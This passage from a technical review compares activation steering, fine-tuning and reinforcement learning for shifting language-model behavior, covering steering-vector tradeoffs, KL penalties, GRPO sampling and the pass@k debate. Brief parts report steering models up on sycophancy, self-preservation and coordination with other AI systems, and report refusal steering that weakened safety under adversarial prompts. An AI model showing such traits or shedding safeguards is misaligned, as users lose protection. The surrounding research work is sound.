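- An adapter after the block gives b(x + F(x)). It scales both outputs equally, so the output for 1 is always −2 times the output for −1, but the target requires −1.5 times.
- A fixed vector gives x + F(x) + c. It moves both outputs by the same amount, so they always differ by 3, but the target requires a difference of 5.

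Fine-tuning and an adapter together can produce 2x + F(x), which gives both target values. The proof covers a single block and freezes the weights inside F. Fine-tuning a whole model can change those weights and compensate in other layers, so the proof doesn't show that either method alone would fail on a real task. When Adila and colleagues trained LoRA and an adapter together while keeping them from learning the same changes, the combination matched or beat every alternative in five of nine comparisons.

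### Fixed vectors and trained adapters

The example with a single number also shows the basic weakness of a fixed vector, which is that it adds the same amount whether or not the text calls for it. Prompts do not work this way. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how an instruction in the prompt changes a model's activations, and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. They then trained a steering method that keeps one direction v but varies its strength:

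h ← h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × v

Here w and b are trained along with v. The table shows how often instruction-trained models followed formatting instructions that the prompt left out, except in the last column, where the prompt included them.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed vector, one layer | Varying strength, one layer | Fixed vectors, all layers | Instruction in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
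| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 11.9% | 11.6% | 62.8% | 61.9% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6% | 10.7% | 54.9% | 36.9% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 19.0% | 62.7% | 69.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4% | 13.4% | 66.1% | 50.4% | 85.7% |

A fixed vector at one layer hardly helped, although Heyman and Vandeputte kept α at 1 in this test, and tuning it might have improved the result. The gap between fixed and varying vectors was smaller for personality traits such as sycophancy. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, at equal coherence, a difference-in-means vector scored 46, a trained fixed vector 79 and the varying version 91.

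Fixed vectors seem to work better for broad traits than for specific requirements. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested targets at three levels of detail on Gemma 2 9B Instruct. Difference-in-means vectors scored 2.76 at the broadest level and 0.07 at the most specific. Scores for trained vectors fell from 2.94 to 1.72, while those for prompting stayed around 3.0.

Fixed vectors can still have a large effect when they are trained and applied at every layer. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski et al., 2025) trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B went from 1% to 70% on GSM8K, compared with 76% after full fine-tuning. The 1% probably understates the model's ability, because answers only counted if they were in a required format. The instruction-trained version went from 66% to 87% with either method.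 On the harder MATH problems, the vectors trailed full fine-tuning by 5 points on Llama 3.1 8B and beat it by 7 on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Sinii and colleagues take these results as evidence that the base models could already reason and that the vectors only amplified this ability. They state as a working assumption that a vector can't create new features, but the surjectivity results don't support such a limit if the vectors are unrestricted. The small size of fixed vectors is a stronger reason to doubt that they teach a model much. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one vector per layer adds up to about 131,000 numbers, or 262 kilobytes at 16 bits each, which leaves little room for knowledge that the base model lacks.

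## How hard activations can be pushed before output degrades

Increasing the strength α of a steering vector makes the wanted behavior more likely, but it also disturbs unrelated computation, and eventually the output becomes unusable.

### Why damage catches up with the effect

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, analyze a model that answers with a single token. They make three assumptions:

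- The change in the final hidden state is proportional to α.
- That change favors every wanted answer over every unwanted one by at least some margin.
- On questions unrelated to the behavior, the change is random with respect to which answer is correct.

The first two imply that each unit of α multiplies the odds of a wanted answer by at least a constant factor:

odds of a wanted answer ≥ (odds without steering) × exp(mα)

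Here m is the smallest logit advantage that one unit of α gives a wanted answer over an unwanted one. Wolf and colleagues write this bound with a hyperbolic tangent, and their main text leaves out a factor of ½ that appears in the proof.

The third assumption explains the damage. Suppose the correct answer to an unrelated question has probability 0.8 and two wrong answers have 0.1 each. Relative to the correct answer, steering raises one wrong answer's logit by d and lowers the other's by d. Exponentiating makes the rise count for more than the fall, so for small d the total weight of the wrong answers grows with d². Accuracy falls to 78% at d = 0.5, 72% at d = 1 and 52% at d = 2. The general bound is

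P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) × c × (1 + k²α²/2)]

where P₀ is the unsteered probability of a correct answer, k is the size of the random disturbance per unit of α, and c allows for slack in the bound.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that mild steering is worthwhile because the benefit at first grows linearly while the damage grows quadratically. They acknowledge that this depends on the model already showing the behavior fairly often. The table extends the example with m = 2 and d = 0.5α, roughly the sizes they measured.

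| Strength α | Accuracy on the unrelated question | Behavior that starts at 1% | Behavior that starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 7% | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 72% | 36% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 52% | 97% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 19% | over 99.9% | 55% |

The common behavior gains 35 percentage points while accuracy falls by 8 points, but the rare one hardly appears until the model has lost most of its accuracy. The strength needed grows with the logarithm of how rare the behavior is, as the minimum KL divergence does, but with activation steering each further increase in strength reduces accuracy more than the last.

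The theorem is weaker evidence of damage than the example suggests. In the paper's tests, c was at most 0.5, so the bound stays above the unsteered accuracy until kα exceeds about 1.4. For the fitted values of k, 0.33 to 0.66, the theorem doesn't imply any loss until α exceeds about 2 to 4.

On Llama 2 13B and its chat version, a steering strength of α = 2.5 was enough to shift the balance from unwanted to wanted answers for every behavior tested. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about law, genetics and computer science peaked near α = 0 and fell along a curve on either side, with only a moderate loss at α = 2.5.

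Wolf and colleagues also claim that a large enough vector guarantees the wanted behavior. But they found that the change in the final state was proportional to α only when α was small. The rescaling before the unembedding matrix also limits how far the state can move.

### Too much strength weakens the trait itself

In a one-token model, the desired answer keeps getting more likely as α rises, but this doesn't hold for longer text, because a response that has collapsed into repetition no longer expresses the desired behavior. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, using difference-in-means vectors at layer 15 and strengths from 1 to 20. For most behaviors, GPT-4.1's rating of the trait rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at high strengths.

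The peak depended on the kind of behavior. The next table compares the same model's average trait scores, out of 100, under steering and under a prompt describing what it should be.

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Undesirable traits, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
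| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak infer that steering can bring out dispositions but can't supply knowledge. Their most consistent finding is the low score for public figures, who also came last when they varied the steering strength. The rest of the ranking is less certain, because in those tests stock characters and style rules peaked highest, above personality traits, which contradicts the table.

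The study's explanation also goes beyond what it measured. Prompting scored 89.1 on public figures, so the model knew enough about these people to imitate them. The steering that failed used one vector at one layer, built from 200 examples. Talking like a pirate takes little factual knowledge, yet steering lost more than 20 points there too. A simpler explanation is that an impersonation requires different words at different moments, while a fixed vector pushes the same way at every token. A test of the knowledge explanation would compare steering toward a scientist's manner of speaking with steering toward facts about the same scientist's life, but the study doesn't separate them.

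Steering also raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting. This increase may reflect degraded output, since a model also makes things up when its output becomes incoherent, though Bas and Novak take it as a sign that the trait is easy to amplify. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49 for steering and about 88 for prompting, so many steered responses were badly degraded.

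Developers would like to know in advance which behaviors will steer well. Bas and Novak found no correlation between trait scores and the distance between positive and negative examples (r = −0.05). But Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions and found that steering was more reliable when the positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering vector. Both results can be right, because separation depends on spread as well as distance. Two groups whose averages are 2 units apart overlap heavily if each has a standard deviation of 5, while groups whose averages are 1 unit apart are easy to tell apart if each has a standard deviation of 0.2. Braun also found that steering worked better when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions.

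### Choosing a strength under a capability budget

A developer can first set a limit on damage to the output and then look for the strongest steering effect within that limit. Raj (2026) did this in *How Far Can You Steer?* for Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Each model was steered up and down on seven behaviors, giving 56 cases: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, self-preservation, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AI systems.

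The vectors came from contrastive activation addition, a version of difference-in-means that uses pairs of opposite answers to the same question. Raj measured each behavior by the probability a model gave to whichever of two answers matched the behavior. He picked the layer with the largest effect, then tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. A strength passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the budget on all three protected tests: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). He kept the passing strength with the largest effect and tested it unchanged on new questions of every kind.

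| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases with any steering | Held up on new questions | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

With a 1-point limit on accuracy loss, not steering was the best choice in 32 cases. The behavioral effect persisted in 23 of the other 24. In those 24 cases, steering exceeded the accuracy limit much more often than it lost the behavioral effect.

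Some of those failures are probably statistical noise, as Raj acknowledges, so the 37.5% figure doesn't mean that 62.5% of the settings did real damage. Suppose a steering vector changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse. It does no harm on average, but the confidence interval reaches about 1 point below the measured change, so the vector would fail a 1-point budget about half the time on that test alone. Choosing the largest effect among the passing strengths also favors settings that passed by luck, just as best-of-n favors drafts whose reward-model scores are too high.

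Steering had modest effects. Across the 109 distinct settings chosen under any budget, it moved the probability of the matching answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points on new questions, compared with 12.5 during selection. Moving a behavior from 50% to 62.4% takes a KL divergence of at least 0.03 nats, far less than the shifts that rare behaviors require.

To test whether a vector's direction mattered, Raj compared each setting with 20 control vectors of each of three kinds. The first kind had the same length as the real vector but a random direction. The second came from the same examples as the real vector, with the positive and negative labels randomly swapped. The third was a random vector scaled to cause about the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts as the real one. The real vectors had average effects of 8 to 17 points, depending on the model, while no kind of control averaged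 more than 1.4 points on any model, which indicates that the effect depended on the vector's direction and not just on how much it disturbed the model.

Some individual controls had stronger effects than those averages suggest. The real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls in 96% of settings when the controls were random vectors of equal length, 84% when they were random vectors matched on KL divergence, and only 72% when they were vectors made with swapped labels. Swapping labels at random leaves some vectors partly aligned with the original direction, so an occasional strong effect is expected.

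### From multiple choice to longer answers

A setting can pass all three protected tests and still worsen the model's performance elsewhere. With the settings chosen under the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell by an average of 10 points. Raj used only 64 problems, so this estimate is rough, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly a model predicts it, rose by 6.6%, enough to make a 100-token passage about 600 times less likely.

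Small errors add up over the steps of a math solution, but a multiple-choice test that reads a single answer token wouldn't show this.

The behavioral effects also carried over unevenly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated free-form answers to 24 prompts per behavior on a scale of 0 to 4, with no indication of which answers were steered.

| Behavior | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
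| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose whichever way the vector pointed, as it would if steering were damaging the output in general. On Llama 3.1, some answers were still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit, for 7 of 24 prompts when the vector was meant to reduce refusal and 5 of 24 when it was meant to increase hallucination. Raj removed these prompts before rating, so the scores leave out the worst failures.

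Transfer to other multiple-choice questions went better. Vectors built from sycophantic answers on one subject, either politics or language research, moved answers on the other in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. Where the original effect was clear, the median vector kept a little under half of it on the new subject.

### Measuring what else steering changes

Most studies check for side effects on a few tests, and the result depends on which ones. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The task was to work a given concept into an answer on another subject. The paper averaged eleven measures of damage, covering fluency, knowledge, math, safety and bias. On both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage.

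The table shows part of the comparison on the 2B model, with each method at the strength that gave it the best overall score. Each figure is a change on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Trained vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
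| Varying strength, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The last two rows use Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which adjusts the strength at every token. Applied at all layers, it produced four times the effect of the difference-in-means vector with a quarter of the loss in fluency. It also had a much larger effect than prompting, but its answers strayed further from the question. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the developer values each property, and Yang and colleagues weight all eleven measures equally. When they steered a single layer, they used layer 20 in both models. That is close to the end of the 2B model but about halfway through the 9B model, and Raj found that the best depth differs between models.

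Steering tends to degrade output more on unfamiliar input, even when its intended effect is no stronger. On prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, steering with the difference-in-means vector induced the concept about as strongly as on English prompts, but reduced relevance and fluency more than twice as much.

Side effects can also appear in behaviors close to the target. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. A difference-in-means vector raised the share of such requests that Llama 3.2 3B answered from 68% to 100%. General abilities mostly held up, although one trained vector cut Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on MMLU from 62% to 33%. The models also kept refusing most plainly harmful requests, but they became less safe under adversarial prompts, a decline that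 tests covering only general knowledge and ordinary requests would have missed.

### Penalizing changes to the output

One remedy is to choose vectors that change the output no more than necessary. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add a separate vector at each position, just before the model computes its logits. Their program samples a batch of responses, scores them, and adjusts the vectors to raise the reward minus a penalty. Doing this for every prompt takes far more computation than adding a stored vector.

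The penalty is based on an approximation to the KL divergence at each position:

KL ≈ ½ × (variance of the logit changes, weighted by the base model's probabilities)

This formula doesn't penalize adding 3 to every logit, which is correct because the change leaves the probabilities the same. A penalty on the length of the vector would be positive for the same change.

The results below are for the 1.2-billion-parameter model LFM2.5 on 100 prompts asking for general advice. The reward is for the best response found during the search, and the divergence is summed over text written by the unsteered model.

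| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with the approximate KL penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 nats |
| Steering with no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 nats |
| Steering with a penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.9 nats |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | not measured |

The penalty cut the divergence by more than two-thirds without reducing the reward. But 47.5 nats is still large compared with best-of-256, which the standard formula puts at no more than 4.5 nats. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because best-of-n's divergence refers to the text it returns. Across seven combinations of model and task, the method had the highest average reward in six, counting a tie with best-of-n on code written by Llama 3 8B. The other code results are more convincing than the reward scores because unit tests judged the programs. On the two smaller models, the method's programs passed 2 to 4 percentage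 points more tests than best-of-n's.

The approximation is accurate only for small changes, as Entesari and colleagues state, and it greatly underestimates the KL divergence when a rare token becomes likely. Raising one token's probability from 1% to 50% produces a divergence of 1.6 nats, but the formula gives 0.1. If the token starts at one in a billion, the true divergence is 9.7 nats and the formula gives about 0.0000002. The penalty therefore does little to limit the large shifts that a rare behavior would need.

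### Removing unrelated directions from the vector

Another remedy is to remove accidental features of the examples, such as a shared topic, from the steering vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing many concepts at once.

Their method, CCS, first subtracts the average over all concepts from the target concept's average. It then computes

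A = (scatter of the target's activations) − r × (average scatter of the other concepts' activations)

where scatter is a matrix recording how far activations lie from the overall average in each direction, and r sets how strongly to suppress what the concepts share. The eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues are directions in which the target varies and the others mostly don't. CCS keeps only the part of the vector that lies along those directions.

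To test this, Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of the examples for each concept from a single topic. The unfiltered vector then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its score fell by 46%. The filtered vector had a similarity of 0.07, and its score fell by only 12%.

The AxBench benchmark scores responses from 0 to 2 for expressing a concept while staying fluent and relevant. On it, CCS beat the next-best of six other steering methods by 48% to 70% on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. CCS scored 0.78 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 on Gemma 2 9B, while a simple prompt scored 0.97 and 1.03. Part of CCS's lead over the other steering methods came from tuning two settings for each concept. With the same settings for every concept, it scored 0.61 and 0.70. In a separate study, 23 people rated 296 responses and ranked the five methods in the same order as the automatic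 judge.

The filtered vector also worked better in long conversations. After 20 turns with Qwen3 8B, 80% of replies were both fluent and on concept, compared with 71% for a system prompt and 10% for a difference-in-means vector. This test covered only five concepts.

### How much further better vectors can go

When a steering vector does less damage to the text, developers can push it harder before quality falls below a fixed standard. Xenos and colleagues recorded how strongly each method could express emotions and personality traits while fluency and relevance both stayed above 85%. On Gemma 2 9B, the emotion score rose from 79 with a difference-in-means vector to 89 with CCS, and the personality score rose from 77 to 82. Bas and Novak saw a related effect with a vector for a vegan character. When they built it from more examples, the best strength increased and quality collapsed at a higher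 strength.

In the model of Wolf and colleagues, if a new vector causes half as much random disturbance as an old one for the same effect, a developer can double the strength with the same loss of accuracy. Doubling the strength doubles the change in the log-odds of a behavior. If the old vector could raise a behavior's probability from one in a thousand to one half, the new one could raise the probability of a rarer behavior from one in a million to one half.

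None of these studies tested that prediction. AxBench comes closest, because unsteered models score only about 0.16 on it, but it doesn't include estimates of how rare each concept is. Most of the other targets were traits or answers that the models already produced fairly often. The evidence so far is that better vectors bring out such behaviors more strongly at a given output quality. This moves models further from their base distribution, but not nearly as far as a one-in-a-billion behavior would require.

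Some behaviors need a different push at each step, which a fixed vector can't provide even without random disturbance. Finding the right vector for each step takes training or a search like the one Entesari and colleagues run for every prompt.

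## Fine-tuning on outside text and on the model's own samples

Fine-tuning changes the weights that respond to context, so it can learn to shift the model's output differently at each step of a response. Small weight changes act much like shifts in the activations, but a developer can keep training until the changes are large. How far fine-tuning moves the model depends on where the training text comes from. Supervised training can use outside text that includes responses the model would almost never write, but in reinforcement learning a behavior has to appear in the model's own samples before training can reward it.

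### Gradients on unlikely tokens

In supervised training, the model reads a supplied text and gives a probability p to each token that actually comes next. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, −ln p. With softmax, a step that reduces this loss pushes the logits by amounts proportional to

target token: 1 − p

any other token: −(that token's probability)

If the target token has a probability of 0.9, the push on its logit is 0.1. If its probability is one in a million, the push is 0.999999, and at one in a billion the push is even closer to 1. The push is therefore strongest on unlikely tokens and nearly the same for all very unlikely ones.

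If each step raises the target's logit by 0.1 × (1 − p), where p is the target's probability, then raising p from one in a million to one half takes about 150 steps, ignoring the fall in the other logits. Starting from one in a billion takes about 220. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the behavior's rarity, as the minimum KL divergence does. These counts are only illustrative, because real training changes weights, which each affect many tokens in many contexts.

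Supervised training also uses every token of the text at once, predicting each from the correct earlier tokens. If each token in a 20-token response has probability 0.1, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to each correct token's logit is 0.9 at the first update, and training does not depend on sampling the response.

Reinforcement learning instead raises the average reward. If the reward is 1 for one particular token and 0 for all others, the average reward is p, the token's probability, and its gradient with respect to that token's logit is p × (1 − p). This is p times the supervised gradient, so when p is one in a million, it is a million times smaller. Training estimates this gradient from samples, so in practice nearly every batch gives no signal, and the rare batch that contains a success gives a large one.

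### Waiting for the first success

Suppose a behavior has probability 10⁻⁶ and the program draws 16 responses at each of 1,000 steps. The chance that any of these 16,000 responses shows the behavior is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^16,000 ≈ 1.6%

In more than 98% of such runs, the reward for this behavior has no effect. A 95% chance of at least one success would require three million responses, or about 187,000 steps. Both figures assume that the probability stays at 10⁻⁶ until the first success, although training on other prompts could raise or lower it.

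Many reasoning models are products of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that draws a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

With one success among 16 responses, the success gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that a group of eight responses contains no success 43% of the time when the success rate is 10%, 92% at 1%, and 98% at 0.2%.

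In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence by changing the starting probability of an exact line from the film *Forrest Gump*. They used supervised training to make the line more likely in some copies of a model and to suppress it in others, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only the complete line. The copies that had seen the line in supervised training learned it quickly, while those with the line suppressed never did. Among unmodified models, Qwen2-7B started at about 3.5% and succeeded after about 40 steps without progress, while Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and failed.

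That last failure is a little surprising, since at a 0.5% success rate about one response in 200 should succeed. The successes were probably too scattered to build on.

The outcome changed when Clay and colleagues also gave partial credit, rewarding responses for being close to the target, as measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. They report that reinforcement learning can then teach behaviors with a negligible starting probability. This works because each small improvement is common enough to find, which is also why stepwise checking takes so much less computation than sampling whole drafts. But whoever writes such a reward must already know the target, and could have trained the model on it directly. Partial credit is more useful when a program can measure progress without having the answer.

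### Installing something new

The *Forrest Gump* experiment is a clean example of supervised training supplying what reinforcement learning could not find, but it involves a single sentence. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a practical skill. They trained Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B to write specifications in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A specification states what inputs a program accepts and what outputs are correct.

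The unmodified 9B model wrote an acceptable specification in 0.2% of attempts. Its pass@4, the share of problems with at least one success in four attempts, was 0.7%. Supervised training on 19,492 examples raised pass@4 to 24.3%. The same training raised the 27B model's pass@4 from 14.3% to 40.7%.

Larger models, mainly Kimi-K3, wrote the first examples. Wang and colleagues then had the fine-tuned 27B model write more, kept the ones that passed their checks, and retrained the original model on the enlarged set. The outside text had made successes common enough for the model's own samples to be worth training on. In a separate comparison, pass@4 was 30.7% with the first set of examples and 47.3% after three rounds, though those rounds also used new problems.

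This experiment leaves open whether sampling or steering could have produced the same specifications. The unmodified 9B model occasionally succeeded, and four attempts per problem are little evidence of what thousands would have produced. A stricter test would start from information the model has never seen, such as invented facts, because no prompt that omits the facts could reliably elicit them.

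A model may also fail to use the knowledge that training adds. An early version of the 9B model often failed because it misused items from Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. Wang and colleagues trained the original 9B model further on 43 million tokens, mostly about Mathlib, including lessons on 26,936 of its items. The model got better at predicting such text, but after supervised training on specifications, its pass@4 was 9.8%, compared with 8.2% without the lessons. Adding 1,056 worked problems to the supervised training instead raised pass@4 to 13.7%. Each item appeared in only one lesson, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models need to see a fact presented in many different ways before they can use it.

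Supervised training also damaged other abilities. The 27B model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME math competition fell 53 points, from 84.1% to 31.0%. By comparison, the largest loss Raj allowed for a steering vector was 5 points. Reinforcement learning on the specification task later raised the model's AIME accuracy back to 69.3%.

### The dispute over pass@k

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model could already do. Most of the debate is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer, and it relies mainly on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and a benchmark score averages this over all problems.

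Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another once in 100 attempts. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second once in 10,000 attempts. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%, so the pass@k curves before and after training cross.

Yue and colleagues (2025) made this crossing central to the debate. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) reports that they documented it with six reinforcement learning algorithms and concluded that training concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce.

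Several later results suggest the same. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports 29 school math problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but these successes were not rare, since it got the problems right in 23.5% of single attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do, but a fall of 3.4 points on one model is weak evidence for such a general claim.

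Clay and colleagues discuss how even random rewards can raise math scores. These rewards carry no information about correctness, so any gain must come from what the model already did. They argue that this happens when training covers a narrow range of prompts on which the model already tends to be right, because the most common answers receive the most accidental reward. With a broad range of prompts, random rewards make the model worse.

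Large-k scores also need some caution, because a model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning. The experts in Rao and colleagues' study rejected many such answers, so some of the correct answers the base model finds only at large k may be lucky guesses.

### A few decisions the base model would not make

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* measures the gain from reinforcement learning and examines what it consists of. On 120 AIME problems, the training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 samples per problem, the trained model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%.

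The paper then combined the two models by comparing their most probable tokens at each position. Where these differed, at about 4% of positions, the combined system used the trained model's token, and everywhere else it sampled from the base model. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. At k = 256 it solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model alone, although its lead over the base model was not statistically clear. Some of the gain from training therefore did not depend on the loss of variety that came with it.

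Cruder ways of copying the trained model worked much less well. The trained model usually begins its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before rechecking a step, but forcing "Wait" at positions chosen by a fixed rule lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. These words help only where the reasoning needs them, so a fixed push toward them fails here, as a fixed steering vector often does for the same reason.

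### Training as a tilt over shared strategies

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives conditions under which a gain at k = 1 must cost success at large k. The theorem describes a model with a fixed list of strategies that it applies to every problem. It chooses strategy j with probability w_j, and that strategy solves problem x with probability q_xj. The success rate on problem x is therefore

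p_x = sum of w_j × q_xj over all strategies j

Training tilts the base distribution over strategies instead of responses. The reward for a strategy is its average success rate across all problems, and τ, which replaces 1/β, increases as training continues.

Suppose strategy A always solves 90% of the problems, strategy B always solves the other 10%, and neither solves any of the other's problems. On every problem, the base model uses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, so its pass@1 is 82%. After training with τ = 5, the model uses B only 0.2% of the time, and its pass@1 rises to 90%. But its pass@100 is only 92%, compared with over 99.9% for the base model, whose 100 attempts almost always include B.

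Liu first assumes that each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems. Taking probability away from any strategy then lowers success on the problems only it can solve, so every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem. More generally, every gain on one problem requires a loss on another exactly when some set of positive problem weights gives every strategy the same weighted score. With such weights, moving probability between strategies leaves the weighted total of success rates unchanged, so a rise on one problem must be offset by a fall on another. In the example, the weighted scores are equal when each of B's problems counts nine times as much as each of A's.

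A lower success rate on some problem does not by itself make the pass@k curves cross, since the problem may be easy enough that the trained model still solves it within a few attempts. Liu also assumes that the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies whose average success rate is below the base model's pass@1. Training makes all of these strategies less likely, so the hardest problems become harder and the base model must have the higher pass@k once k is large enough.

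The derivation shows what a crossing requires, but Liu's conclusion that "reinforcement cannot widen the reasoning frontier" is stronger than the derivation supports. A language model reads the problem before it chooses a strategy. If training taught the language model in the example to recognize which problems need B, it could solve every problem on the first attempt. Liu proves that if each problem had a separate policy, exact training would never lower success on any of them. The derivation also holds q_xj fixed, so it assumes that training can't improve a strategy or create a new one, which is the point in dispute.

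*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) relies on a related theorem by Wu and colleagues. Under this theorem, any correct response whose probability exceeds some small threshold after reinforcement learning already exceeded it in the base model. This can't follow from the tilt alone, because the right β raises a behavior's probability from one in a billion to one in two, past any threshold in between. The theorem also assumes that responses below the threshold are too rare for training to detect.

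Lee and colleagues address this by changing the distribution that the KL penalty keeps the model close to. They multiply the base probabilities by a guide function that favors neglected responses, and prove that for any given correct response, some guide function would raise it above the threshold. Choosing that function requires knowing which response to favor, so in practice they use signals such as next-token entropy. They report higher pass@1 and pass@256 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model.

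### How training loses rare solutions

Zhou starts from the same tilt but concludes that training loses solutions because of finite sampling. The exact tilt cannot explain the loss, since for a single problem it raises the success rate whenever that rate is above zero. But if a problem's correct solutions are rare, most groups of samples contain none and give no signal. Meanwhile, updates on other problems change the shared weights and can make the rare solutions rarer before training has ever reinforced them.

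Under this diagnosis, losses should concentrate on problems the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Easier problems supply enough successes, and the base model solves harder ones too rarely for much to be lost. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, in three separate runs. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. On a diagnostic set of 3,000 problems, pass@256 fell by 39 points in the predicted range. The size of this effect is uncertain because the counts behind it conflict. One table lists an average of 654 lost problems in that range, while another lists 201 across all ranges.

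Zhou also tried to prevent the loss. For each problem, the program first draws eight responses from the base model. If none is correct, training uses no reward on that problem, only a penalty for diverging from the base model. With this change, pass@1 reached 29.0% and pass@256 reached 73.0%, both higher than for the base model or ordinary GRPO. Stopping GRPO after 300 steps instead of 1,000 gave 25.0% and 70.2% in a single run.

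A large gain at k = 1 can come without a loss at k = 256. Liu interprets the change as only moving the crossing to a larger k, which these measurements can neither confirm nor rule out.

### Crossings that depend on the token limit

Yang asks how many of the published crossings are real. Evaluators cap response length and mark a response wrong if it reaches the cap before giving an answer. Base models often give longer responses than their trained versions, so a tight cap lowers the base models' scores more.

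The effect can be large. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems, using up to 64 samples per problem at the lowest and highest limits and 256 at the middle one.

| Token limit | Base responses cut off | Trained responses cut off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No crossing |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible crossing, not statistically supported |
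| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Statistically supported crossing |

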